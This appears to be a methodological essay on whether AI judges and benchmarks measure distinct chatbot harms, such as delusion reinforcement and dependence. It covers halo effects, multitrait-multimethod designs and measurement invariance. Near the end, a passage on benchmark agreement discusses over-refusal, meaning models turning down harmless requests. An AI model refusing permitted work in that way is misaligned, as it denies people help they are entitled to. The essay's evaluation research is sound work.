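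The S of 0.945 may be too favorable. Chen and colleagues planned five types of control edit but dropped two because the annotators couldn't agree on whether they changed the claim. Both made the text longer, so the figure doesn't measure sensitivity to length, one of the best-known biases of AI judges. Some of the padding was not neutral, since phrases like "as is well known" make a claim sound better supported. Harm researchers would face the same difficulty. A tester might add "I'm always here for you" as harmless warmth, but some clinicians would say it encourages dependence.

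*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to SIM-VAIL's, with a much worse result. The test used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. For each criterion, a language model wrote one reply meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict between the two replies in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Both models were small and old, and some of the failures may be due to the model that wrote the replies. Reversing a verdict is also harder than ranking two replies correctly, because a judge that scores them 9 and 7 has the order right but may give both the same verdict. The 37.7% therefore can't be compared directly with SIM-VAIL's 0.98.

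Bagaria and colleagues also kept the reply the same and reversed the criterion. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of replies from one chatbot and 32.2% from another. If a judge gives much the same verdict when the criterion is reversed, its scores on different axes will agree regardless of what the axes are called. This check would take little effort to run on a harm judge because it needs no new conversations.

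### The halo effect

A judge might ignore the criterion because it has already formed an overall impression. Edward Thorndike described this problem in human raters in 1920, after studying how military superiors rated the men under them for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated too strongly and too evenly for him to believe they reflected the men's real qualities. He concluded that superiors tended to think of a man as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling, which he called a halo, influenced each separate rating.

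Correlations can't establish a halo on their own, so the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested for one by experiment in 1977. They showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other, but his face and accent were the same in both. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating.

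A tester could do the same with a harm judge by keeping the chatbot's words about the songs in the office and changing only what it says about the man's sister. A higher delusion rating would suggest a halo effect but not prove one. A careful clinician might also raise the rating, because a man who stops seeing his sister loses someone who might have questioned his theory about the songs. Clinicians who don't know the purpose of the edit should therefore decide beforehand which ratings ought to change, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did for scientific claims.

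*LLM Judges as Raters* found no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained human markers. But an amount of halo that is tolerable in essay marks may be too much to support a claim that 13 harms are distinct.

Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of their judges' criteria. This looks like a strong halo, but a single overall impression doesn't account for the overall verdicts of one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. The study asked each judge for an overall verdict as well as scores on five criteria, then tested how well the scores predicted the verdict. If both came from one impression, the scores should have predicted the verdict well. They did so fairly well for GPT-4o-mini, leaving 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained, but for DeepSeek they left 87% to 91% unexplained. DeepSeek's verdicts may simply have been noisy,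 and its criteria may have been less correlated than the reported figures, which are averages over four judges.

### Scoring axes one at a time

A common remedy for the halo effect is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time, so that it can't adjust each score to match the last. SIM-VAIL's judge rates all 39 axes together, so rating them separately would mean sending each transcript 39 times.

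*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared the two methods. Three recent AI judges scored about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human ratings. The texts included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Three judges and nine sets of material gave 27 comparisons of accuracy against the human ratings. Scoring the whole rubric at once was clearly better in two, clearly worse in two, and equivalent to within five percentage points in 16. The other seven were inconclusive.

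Individual verdicts changed more than overall accuracy did. The judges' verdicts differed between the two methods for 24.3%, 11.6% and 22.6% of the combinations. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency, because repeating an identical whole-rubric request for a sample of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts. On that sample, switching methods changed more verdicts than repetition did, by 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model could explain part of the difference.

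These results don't show whether separate scoring reduces halo. Separate scoring could change halo without changing accuracy, especially if the human ratings contain halo themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch note that in one benchmark, human ratings of correctness correlate at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. A judge whose correctness scores were influenced by helpfulness would match those ratings better.

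One result hints at spillover. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored each trait separately on a set of essays by English learners, its accuracy ranged from 7.8% for phraseology to 44.6% for cohesion. When it scored the traits together, phraseology rose to 19.4% and cohesion fell to 32.6%, with syntax and vocabulary in between. Scoring the traits together may have drawn their scores closer to each other, but the judge could also have become less harsh in general, since its average score rose.

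A harm researcher could measure this directly by comparing the correlations between axes when the judge scores them together and when it scores each one separately. If the correlations were much lower with separate scoring, scoring the axes together must have inflated them. If they stayed high, halo would still be possible, because a judge asked only about dependence still reads the whole transcript and can be influenced by everything else in it. Separate requests also wouldn't help a judge that misunderstands the criteria and conflates them, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* warns.

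### Checking that the manipulation worked

An experiment can also fail because the intended change never happened. A manipulation check tests for this, usually by asking people what they saw without telling them the experimental conditions.

Bentley ran such a check on VERA-MH's simulated users. The developers had assigned each user a level of suicide risk and a disclosure style (how openly the user would talk about that risk). Clinicians then judged both from the conversations alone. The analysis left out one clinician who had helped write the users and knew the intended levels.

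The clinicians' ratings matched the intended risk level 71.6% of the time (149 of 208 ratings). In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they thought the risk was lower than intended. Some of VERA-MH's users may therefore seem lower-risk than their labels suggest. A chatbot that fails to respond urgently to a "high-risk" user may have been talking to one who didn't seem high-risk to a clinician either.

For disclosure style, the ratings matched the assigned style only 36.5% of the time (65 of 178). With three levels, random guessing would have matched about a third of the time. Some mismatches may reflect differences between clinicians rather than a failure by the simulated user. But a researcher can't use the assigned styles to test whether chatbots miss suicide risk more often when users only hint at it, because the users assigned to hint may not have done so. Bentley says the result reduces confidence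 that VERA-MH can produce the intended disclosure styles.

This check covers the user's side of the conversation and doesn't test whether VERA-MH's five dimensions are distinct. It matters for any experiment that relies on simulated users to bring out one harm at a time. For SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues had doctors rate the realism of the users' messages but didn't ask them to guess each user's vulnerability or aim. A realistic message can still sound like depression when the prompt specified insecure attachment.

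## Do the axes stay distinct when the method of measurement changes?

Most of the evidence so far comes from AI judges scoring transcripts. More ratings from the same judge won't show whether two harms occur together or the judge is only linking them. Researchers can better distinguish these cases by measuring the same harms with methods that have little in common.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a design usually called MTMM. Researchers measure several attributes, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske treat every score as a combination of an attribute and a way of measuring it. A judge's dependence rating may go up because a chatbot encourages dependence or because it sounds warm. The effect of warmth is a method effect for someone measuring dependence,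 though another tester might want to measure that effect.

### Two harms and three methods

Suppose several hundred people agree to share one chatbot conversation each. An AI judge rates every transcript for belief reinforcement and dependence, and a clinician does the same without seeing the judge's ratings. The users fill in a questionnaire about what the chatbot did, with items such as "it encouraged me to talk to it instead of to other people". Measuring two harms with three methods gives six scores per conversation, with 15 correlations between them.

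The questionnaire asks users about the chatbot's behaviour rather than how dependent they feel, because the judge and the clinician rate the chatbot's behaviour. Beliefs are harder to ask about. The man who heard messages in the office music might say that the chatbot never misled him, so a better item would ask whether the chatbot agreed with ideas that his friends doubt.

Campbell and Fiske look for four things in the correlations:

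1. Scores for the same harm correlate across methods, strongly enough to justify further study.
2. These correlations are higher than those between different harms measured by different methods.
3. They are also higher than those between different harms measured by the same method.
4. The harms show a similar pattern of correlations whichever methods the researchers use.

Agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct is evidence of convergent validity. The other comparisons concern discriminant validity, which is whether measures of different constructs are distinguishable. Comparing patterns of correlations takes at least three harms, because two harms have only one correlation between them.

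In an invented version of this study, each standardised score is

score = 0.6 × construct + 0.6 × method + error

The construct and the method each account for 36% of the variance, and error for the other 28%. The two constructs correlate at 0.3. The three methods' contributions are unrelated to each other and to the constructs. The correlations can then take only three values:

- Same harm, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
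- Different harms, same method: 0.36 × 0.3 + 0.36 = 0.47
- Different harms, different methods: 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.11

| | Judge: beliefs | Judge: dependence | Clinician: beliefs | Clinician: dependence | User: beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: dependence | 0.47 | | | | |
| Clinician: beliefs | 0.36 | 0.11 | | | |
| Clinician: dependence | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.47 | | |
| User: beliefs | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.11 | |
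| User: dependence | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

These scores fail the test, even though constructs that correlate at 0.3 are clearly different. The judge's and clinician's ratings of the same harm correlate at 0.36. That is higher than the 0.11 correlation between their ratings of different harms, but lower than the 0.47 correlation between the judge's own ratings of different harms. The judge's belief rating therefore predicts the judge's dependence rating better than the clinician's dependence rating does.

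To see when scores like these would pass, let c² be the share of variance due to the construct, m² the share due to the method, and φ the correlation between the constructs. The same harm correlates at c² across methods, and different harms correlate at c²φ + m² within a method. The scores pass only if

m² < c²(1 − φ)

To pass the test in the example, the method's share would have to fall from 0.36 to below 0.25. If the two constructs correlated at 0.6, the share would have to be below 0.14. So the more often two harms really occur together, the harder the test is to pass.

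Failing the same-method comparison doesn't mean that two harms are the same. Comparing 0.36 with 0.11 is a fairer test of whether they are, because neither correlation includes the effect of a shared method. Dividing 0.11 by 0.36 gives about 0.3, the true correlation between the constructs. Campbell and Fiske considered comparisons across methods the most generally relevant, and they thought that failing the same-method comparison was probably typical of research on individual differences.

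Some of the real data they collected looked much worse. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of a trait never correlated above 0.16 with the test of that trait. A researcher with only the classmates' ratings could have mistaken an effect of the rating method for a real link between courtesy and honesty.

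### How different the methods have to be

Two AI judges with similar training may make similar mistakes, though a developer might find it easier to use them than to recruit clinicians and users. Contreras used human ratings as the main standard because AI judges may share biases with the models they rate.

Suppose the method parts of two judges' scores correlate at 0.8, and everything else in the example stays the same. The judges' agreement on one harm rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.8, or 0.65. The whole increase comes from shared method, which now makes up 44% of the agreement. Ratings of different harms now correlate at 0.40 when they come from different judges, and still at 0.47 when they come from one judge. The scores now pass because 0.65 is higher than both, even though the judges' dependence ratings contain no more information about dependence than before.

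Passing with two judges is still evidence that the judges tell the two axes apart. The gap between 0.65 and 0.40 is the same as the gap between 0.36 and 0.11, and Campbell and Fiske point out that this relative comparison still holds when methods overlap. However, the example assumes that the shared method affects both axes equally. If both judges mistake affection for dependence, the error affects only one axis and will look like part of the construct in the matrix. A clinician or a user would be more likely to expose the error.

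Campbell and Fiske place reliability, the agreement between very similar methods, on a continuum with validity, the agreement between very different ones. The 0.91 correlation between SIM-VAIL's two AI judges and the 0.96 agreement between its reworded rubrics are close to the reliability end. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) framework for language models that treats paraphrasing a prompt as one method and translating it as another. Paraphrasing and translation are useful checks, but they are small changes compared with asking a different kind of observer.

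Human raters are not always independent of each other either. In an assessment of 124 clinical psychologists, staff, teammates and the psychologists themselves rated 22 traits. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71 between staff and teammates, 0.48 between staff and self, and 0.46 between teammates and self. The staff had been able to see the teammates' ratings, which may partly explain the 0.71. The same problem would arise if clinicians saw an AI judge's scores before giving their own, and probably a milder version if they were given the judge's rubric.

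Unequal reliability also distorts the comparison. If a doctor's ratings are much noisier than the AI judge's, as in the SIM-VAIL study, the noise lowers the agreement between doctor and judge but does not change the correlations among the judge's own ratings. This makes the judge's method effect look larger than it is.

Averages over a whole correlation matrix can also hide differences between languages and between symptoms. *EviDial* (2026) compared five protocols for deciding whether a dialogue allows each of nine depression symptoms to be assessed. Across 560 participants, results for the same symptom correlated at 0.74 on average between protocols, while results for different symptoms correlated at 0.31 within a protocol. The same-symptom and different-symptom averages were 0.84 and 0.51 for the Chinese dialogues, and 0.55 and 0.05 for the English ones. The overall average of 0.74 could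 also include a symptom on which the protocols disagree. *EviDial* states that these correlations don't independently confirm construct validity.

### Models that separate harm from method

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye and thought it too early for summary statistics. Later researchers turned to confirmatory factor analysis, which can estimate how much of each score comes from the construct and how much from the method. In the most direct version, the correlated traits and correlated methods model, the score for harm h by method m is

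xₕₘ = λₕₘHₕ + γₕₘMₘ + eₕₘ

Each harm has a factor H and each method has a factor M. The harm factors may correlate with each other, and so may the method factors, but harm factors do not correlate with method factors.

Measuring two harms with three methods gives too few scores to estimate this model. The model has 22 unknowns: six loadings on harms, six loadings on methods, six error variances, one correlation between harms and three between methods. The six scores give only 21 known values (six variances and 15 correlations), so there is no unique solution. Adding a third harm gives 45 known values for 33 unknowns.

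That can still be too little information. In the invented example, all the loadings are equal, so the matrix contains only three different correlations however many harms the researchers add. Two explanations reproduce those correlations exactly. In one, the constructs correlate at 0.3 and the methods are unrelated. In the other, the constructs are unrelated, the methods correlate at 0.23, and each score is 25% construct and 47% method. No amount of data can distinguish these explanations. Real loadings are seldom exactly equal, but when they are close, the software often fails to find a solution or returns an impossible one, such as a negative error variance.

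The correlated uniqueness model avoids most of these failures by dropping the method factors. Each score depends on the harm it measures and a leftover part, and leftover parts from the same method may correlate. But the model assumes that leftover parts from different methods are uncorrelated. If the three methods were three AI judges whose method parts correlated at 0.8, the model would attribute 65% of each score's variance to the harm, when the true figure is 36%, so the judges would appear more accurate than they are. It would also make the two harms appear less distinct, estimating the correlation between them at 0.61 instead of 0.3.

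In 2000, the psychologist Michael Eid proposed another solution, CT-C(M−1), short for "correlated traits, correlated methods minus one". The researcher picks a reference method, such as clinicians' ratings, and gives method factors only to the other methods. Each harm factor then represents the harm as clinicians rate it. The AI judge's method factor represents the consistent part of its ratings that the clinicians' ratings don't predict.

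This model suits a developer who has already decided that clinicians set the standard, but it can't be used to test that decision. If a clinician's overall impression influences both ratings, the model includes this halo effect in the harms themselves. In the example, the clinicians' ratings of the two harms would correlate at 0.47/0.72, or 0.65, after random error was removed, making the harms seem far more closely related than they are. Using users' questionnaires as the reference could give a different result.

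Marsh et al. (2026) stay closer to the original approach by extending Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the attributes would correlate without random error in the scores. Starting with the plain matrix seems sensible for harm scores, because a statistical model can't make the judge's dependence ratings valid if they don't agree with anyone else's.

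### A shortcut that uses one method

Few researchers collect data by several methods. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) reviewed articles published from 2013 to 2016 in three organisational research journals. Of the 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity, only one used the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) approach.

A popular alternative is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which needs several items per axis but only one method:

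HTMT = r(between) / √(r(within A) × r(within B))

Here r(between) is the average correlation between items from different axes, and each r(within) is the average correlation between items from the same axis. Researchers usually take a ratio above 0.85, or above 0.90 for closely related axes, as a sign that the two axes aren't distinct. Others check whether the ratio's confidence interval includes 1.

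Suppose one AI judge scores several items per axis, each with the same make-up as the scores in the example. Items from the same axis correlate at 0.72 and items from different axes at 0.47, so the ratio is 0.65. This correctly suggests two constructs, but it is more than double their true correlation of 0.3. The ratio is too high because it can't separate the judge's method effect from the harms. With a stronger method effect (0.4 × construct + 0.8 × method), the ratio would be 0.86 and the axes would fail the 0.85 cut-off, even though the constructs still correlate at only 0.3.

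The ratio can also be misleadingly low. If a rubric has three nearly identical items on "attachment" and another three on "reliance", the items within each axis will correlate very highly, so the ratio will be low even if attachment and reliance are two names for one harm.

Rönkkö and Cho object to the name HTMT because it suggests a connection with MTMM. They show that HTMT is equivalent to an ordinary correlation corrected for unreliability, using standardised alpha as the reliability estimate, and that researchers have used such corrections for decades. HTMT also requires the items on an axis to measure it equally well and with equal error, which is rarely true. *HTMT2*, which proposes a revised ratio, likewise warns that the original is likely to be biased when items differ in how strongly they reflect the construct. Rönkkö and Cho prefer to estimate the correlation between factors directly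 and report its confidence interval.

Their definition of discriminant validity has no fixed cut-off. Two measures have it if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. A researcher therefore has to say how distinct two harms need to be for the study's purpose. HTMT can't be used for SIM-VAIL, because SIM-VAIL's judge gives one rating per axis.

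### Fifty-six benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of method effects in AI testing, ran 53 language models on 56 general benchmarks. Of these, 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested aspects of safety such as refusal, bias and privacy. The researchers gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label, then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly.

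They first removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, the scores seemed to depend on whether models followed the required answer format. One of these required single-word answers, but the correct answers to 52 of its questions were two words long, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

Among the remaining 48, capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks, and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Two developers who pick different "bias" tests may therefore rank models quite differently.

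Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a statistical model that gave every language model one underlying ability with another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities improved the AUC for predicting held-out answers by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label. Both improvements are small, but they are consistent with the rankings.

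Benchmarks with different labels didn't always measure different things either. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated as strongly across the two groups as within each. Some safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, though by an average of only 0.04. One example is accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark with questions like who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

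Harm axes could have a similar problem. A chatbot that misses a disguised request for a dangerous place may be too agreeable or may not have understood the request. On psychosis-bench, either failure would raise the harm enablement score.

Desai and colleagues tested how well a shared label (reasoning, comprehension or refusal) and a shared scoring format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, exact matching of free text, and an AI judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between AI judges and everything else, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for label, so whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge predicted their similarity much better than whether they shared a label.

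This result doesn't prove that AI judges create the similarity. Only refusal benchmarks used an AI judge, since the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks had answers that a computer could match. Sorting benchmarks by judge therefore puts nearly all the refusal tests in one group and the reasoning and comprehension tests in the other. Reasoning and comprehension tests tend to rank models alike, but because they are labeled as different concepts, the analysis counts that similarity as an effect of their shared format. A fully crossed design, which tests every concept in every format, would avoid this problem, but existing benchmarks don't provide one.

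Two other findings are better evidence of a method effect. The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a refusal benchmark, ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free-text answers. Among bias tests, race and gender scores from one benchmark correlated far more strongly than gender scores from two different benchmarks. The average difference between these correlations was 0.72, so the choice of benchmark mattered much more than the kind of bias it was supposed to measure.

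The main findings held for both older and newer models:

| Comparison | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement within capability labels minus agreement within safety labels | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Coefficient for AI-judge format minus coefficient for label | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Same bias benchmark, different group, minus different benchmark, same group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
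| Correlation between refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |

The last row concerns over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues count refusal and over-refusal as successfully distinct, because models behave differently on the two and over-refusal benchmarks were designed to catch what refusal benchmarks miss. But a strong negative correlation can also come from a single tendency scored in opposite directions, as when a model refuses nearly everything, which is why Rönkkö and Cho's definition ignores the sign of a correlation. The correlation here is −0.42, so the two scores are far from interchangeable.

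Desai and colleagues caution that many benchmarks define their concepts so loosely that weak agreement may reflect different but reasonable definitions. They add that a safety concept may have several parts that need not correlate, like the signs in an Apgar score. Their analysis also doesn't control for differences in general ability, which could make unrelated benchmarks agree. When they rescored four benchmarks with a second AI judge, the results barely changed, but they didn't rescore five others, which relied on specialised judges.

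The study also excluded multi-turn conversations, so it can't show how well scores for dependence or delusions agree. Someone could run the same chatbots through SIM-VAIL and psychosis-bench and compare the two scores for reinforcing beliefs. With ten chatbots, though, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

### A matrix for simulated users

Simulated users make such comparisons cheaper, but their characteristics need to be consistent. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used MTMM to check for this consistency. Language models played 75 fictional characters and public figures, and 200 ordinary users whose personalities were each inferred from a single real chatbot conversation.

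The study measured six personality facets, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in three ways. Each simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions. The choices had fixed scores, and an AI judge rated the open answers.

The researchers ran 360 tests on the 75 well-known personas, covering six facets, three pairs of methods, and 20 combinations of language model and persona description. In 99% of tests, scores for the same facet from different methods had a significant positive correlation. In 79%, that correlation was higher than those between different facets measured by different methods, and in 71%, it was higher than those between different facets measured by the same method. All three conditions held in 68% of tests. For the users inferred from conversations, all three held in 75% of tests in one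 dataset and 63% in the other.

These percentages combine very different results. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three conditions every time. For the well-known personas, creative imagination beat the same-method comparisons in only 18% of its tests. Reporting each harm axis separately would be more useful than giving a single pass rate, because a developer could keep the axes that pass and redefine the others.

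The methods were also less independent than they look, because the same language model produced all three sets of answers for a given persona. Its response tendencies could therefore make the answers agree. Zhang and colleagues point out that a response style that shifted all six facets together wouldn't make the facets distinct from one another, but they can't rule out subtler shared biases. They therefore present the results as a check of internal consistency, not of realism.

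In their data, when the model knew a character only from dialogue, its questionnaire answers correlated at about 0.30 with the public's ratings of that character's personality. Those answers still agreed closely with the model's own behaviour, at 0.74 to 0.81. The public's ratings are rough, but a simulated user could clearly be consistent without resembling the person it is meant to represent.

None of the six facets is a vulnerability like psychosis or insecure attachment. A harm researcher could repeat the design with vulnerabilities like these, preferably with clinicians rating the open answers. VERA-MH's simulated users might not do well in such a test, because clinicians could barely identify their disclosure styles.

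### Seven ratings of one transcript

The disempowerment study covers real users but measures most of its data with only one method. Sharma and colleagues found that as any of the four amplifying factors (authority projection, attachment, reliance and vulnerability) rises from none to severe, more conversations tend to have moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern is clearest for reliance and vulnerability.

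Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs that it had actually occurred also became more common as each factor rose, most strongly for authority projection and attachment. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the factors indicate conditions in which disempowerment is more likely.

This may well be true, but one AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, made all of these ratings from the same transcripts. They correspond to the correlations between different harms within one method in the MTMM design. There are no correlations across methods to compare them with, so the axes can neither pass nor fail. A correlation of 0.47 between attachment and reality distortion, for example, would fit at least three explanations:

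- The constructs correlate at 0.3, and the judge's method effect supplies the rest.
- The constructs are unrelated, and the judge's method effect supplies all of it.
- The two axes measure one construct, and there is no method effect.

A larger sample wouldn't help. With 1.5 million conversations, the correlation would be very precise and just as ambiguous.

Campbell and Fiske give an example in which an apparent general attitude to authority came mostly from the interviews used to measure it. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64. When a checklist measured the same attitudes, the correlations between father and boss across the two methods were only 0.19 and 0.08. Even the two measures of attitudes to bosses didn't agree, correlating at −0.10.

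The axes may also be associated partly because their definitions in the rubric overlap. "You know better than me" is an example of moderate authority projection, and regularly asking "what should I do" is an example of moderate action distortion potential. A user who writes "you know better than me, so what should I do about my marriage?" gives the judge evidence for both in one sentence.

One person labelled 50 of the conversations on all seven axes, which provides a small second method of measurement. An analyst could check whether Claude's attachment ratings correlate more strongly with this person's attachment ratings than with their reality distortion ratings. But with 50 conversations, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.58, so either correlation could easily turn out higher by chance.

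It would also help if one judge rated attachment from the user's messages alone and another rated reality distortion from Claude's replies alone. This would stop a single alarming remark from raising both scores, although replies often echo what the user wrote. Separating the evidence would be harder for value judgements, because the rubric defines severe distortion potential by what the user does. Volunteers could provide a more independent measure by reporting their own attachment or sharing how often they open the app.

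VERA-MH already has better data for a first matrix. Three clinicians and four AI judges rated the same 90 conversations on all five dimensions, so an analyst could compare agreement on each dimension with the correlations between dimensions, both within and across the two kinds of rater. Chatbots almost never failed on two of the dimensions, which leaves three to test. The clinicians and the judges also used the same form. The analyst would again have to exclude conversations rated "not relevant".

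## Do equal scores mean equal harm across users, chatbots and judges?

Suppose a chatbot averages 5 for dependence with English speakers and 6 with Spanish speakers. The chatbot may treat Spanish speakers worse, or the judge may score Spanish conversations more harshly. The same doubt arises when a developer compares teenagers with adults, one chatbot with another, or this year's scores with last year's if the judge has changed.

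### What measurement invariance requires

A score is invariant across groups if its distribution depends only on the true level of the attribute, and not on the group. The psychologist William Meredith set out the modern account in 1993. In symbols,

P(X = x | η, G) = P(X = x | η)

where X is the score, η the true level and G the group. Invariant scores can still have different averages in different groups, as long as the whole difference comes from different true levels.

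Researchers usually test this with several items per attribute and a factor model that allows each group its own values:

x = ν(g) + λ(g) × η + ε

This is the reflective model described earlier plus an intercept, ν(g), which is the expected score on an item in group g when η is 0. Researchers then constrain more and more of the model's parameters to be equal across groups.

| Step | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
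|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which attribute | The general structure only |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Slopes, such as how much dependence rises with each extra hour of use |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average levels |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The spread of scores, and error rates at a shared cut-off |

In an invented example, a chatbot has four conversations in English and four in Spanish. The true levels of harm are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in both languages. An AI judge scores the English conversations 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the Spanish ones 3, 5, 7 and 9. The loading is 1 in both languages, but the Spanish intercept is one point higher.

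Within each language, the judge's scores correlate perfectly with the true levels, and across all eight conversations the correlation is still 0.98. But the average score is 5 in English and 6 in Spanish, so the chatbot falsely appears more harmful in Spanish. If the developer sends every conversation that scores 5 or more to a safety team, it will receive two of the English conversations and three of the Spanish ones.

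### How researchers decide that a step has failed

At each step, researchers check how much worse the model fits. A popular measure is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. In 2002, Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold proposed rejecting invariance if the CFI falls by more than 0.01. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) combines this rule with a limit of 0.015 on the rise in RMSEA, a measure of misfit. The paper tests a questionnaire on problematic AI use across gender and nationality, so its scores come from users' reports about themselves, not from ratings of conversations.

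These rules can conflict. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance between men and women whose questionnaire answers came from a language model. The CFI was 0.954 at the configural step, 0.953 at the metric step and 0.932 at the scalar step. By the usual rule, the fall of 0.021 at the scalar step means that nobody should compare the two groups' averages. An older chi-square test would have rejected the metric step too, because misfit rose by 36.9 for 19 extra constraints, and any rise above 30.1 is significant at the 5% level. The CFI fell by only another 0.001 at the strict step, but the averages still shouldn't be compared, because the strict model includes the intercept constraints that failed at the scalar step.

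Cheung and Rensvold based their cut-off on simulations in which invariance held, so it is better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting real differences. Harm ratings also tend to cluster at the bottom of the scale, unlike the smooth data in such simulations. With 1.5 million conversations, as in the disempowerment study, a chi-square test would reject invariance over trivial differences. A developer would learn more from the estimated difference in intercepts, expressed in points on the rating scale.

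More seriously, these tests can't detect a judge that raises every item's score by the same amount in one language. Suppose the dependence axis has three items with equal loadings, and the judge adds a point to each when the conversation is in Spanish. A model with equal intercepts will still fit perfectly, but the extra point will appear as greater dependence among Spanish speakers. The scalar step fails only if the increase differs between items. To detect a uniform increase, researchers need an outside anchor, such as the same conversation in both languages or ratings by bilingual clinicians.

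### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups on one item that remains after matching them on the attribute. One way to test for it is a logistic regression:

log-odds of failing the item = a + bθ + cG + dθG

Here θ is the overall level of harm, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If c is not zero but d is zero, one group fails the item more often at every level of harm. If d is not zero, the gap between the groups changes with the level of harm. A group that has more harmful conversations will fail more items, but that alone isn't DIF.

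For example, a chatbot might fail a rubric item if it doesn't give the number of a crisis line. Suppose that, among conversations with the same overall score, chatbots fail this item 20% of the time in Britain and 40% of the time in a country with no national crisis line. The odds of failing are 2.7 times as high in the second country. A statistical test can detect this difference, but a clinician has to decide whether the item is unfair to the chatbot or reveals a real gap in the help it offers.

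Testing chatbots this way is difficult because there are few of them. A common guideline for tests of people is to have at least 200 in each group. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* as the largest psychometric analysis of language model safety tests to date, and it covers 192 models in total. When Stewart and colleagues looked for developer differences on HarmBench items, they had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. The number of items they flagged depended heavily on which score they used to match models. They sorted the models into three bands of similar ability, which leaves about four Anthropic models per band, so a single model can change Anthropic's pass rate in a band by about 25 percentage points.

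Many of these models are also versions of one another. If the results of n models correlate at ρ, they carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, the 11 Anthropic models would count as about 1.8 independent models and the 21 OpenAI models as about 1.9, so testing more versions would add little information.

Nobody appears to have published a test of measurement invariance for a conversational harm rubric. The available evidence comes mostly from related tasks, such as scoring refusals, toxic messages and student essays.

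### Users who speak different languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, come closest. They sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of 16 language models, ten times each. Their statistical model is

log-odds of a safe refusal = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

The safety of the language model is θ, with an adjustment δ for each language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is β, and γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt. The remaining effect specific to one prompt in one language is τ, which measures differential item functioning (DIF). The multiplier α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. To fix the scale, the researchers chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to work most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero.

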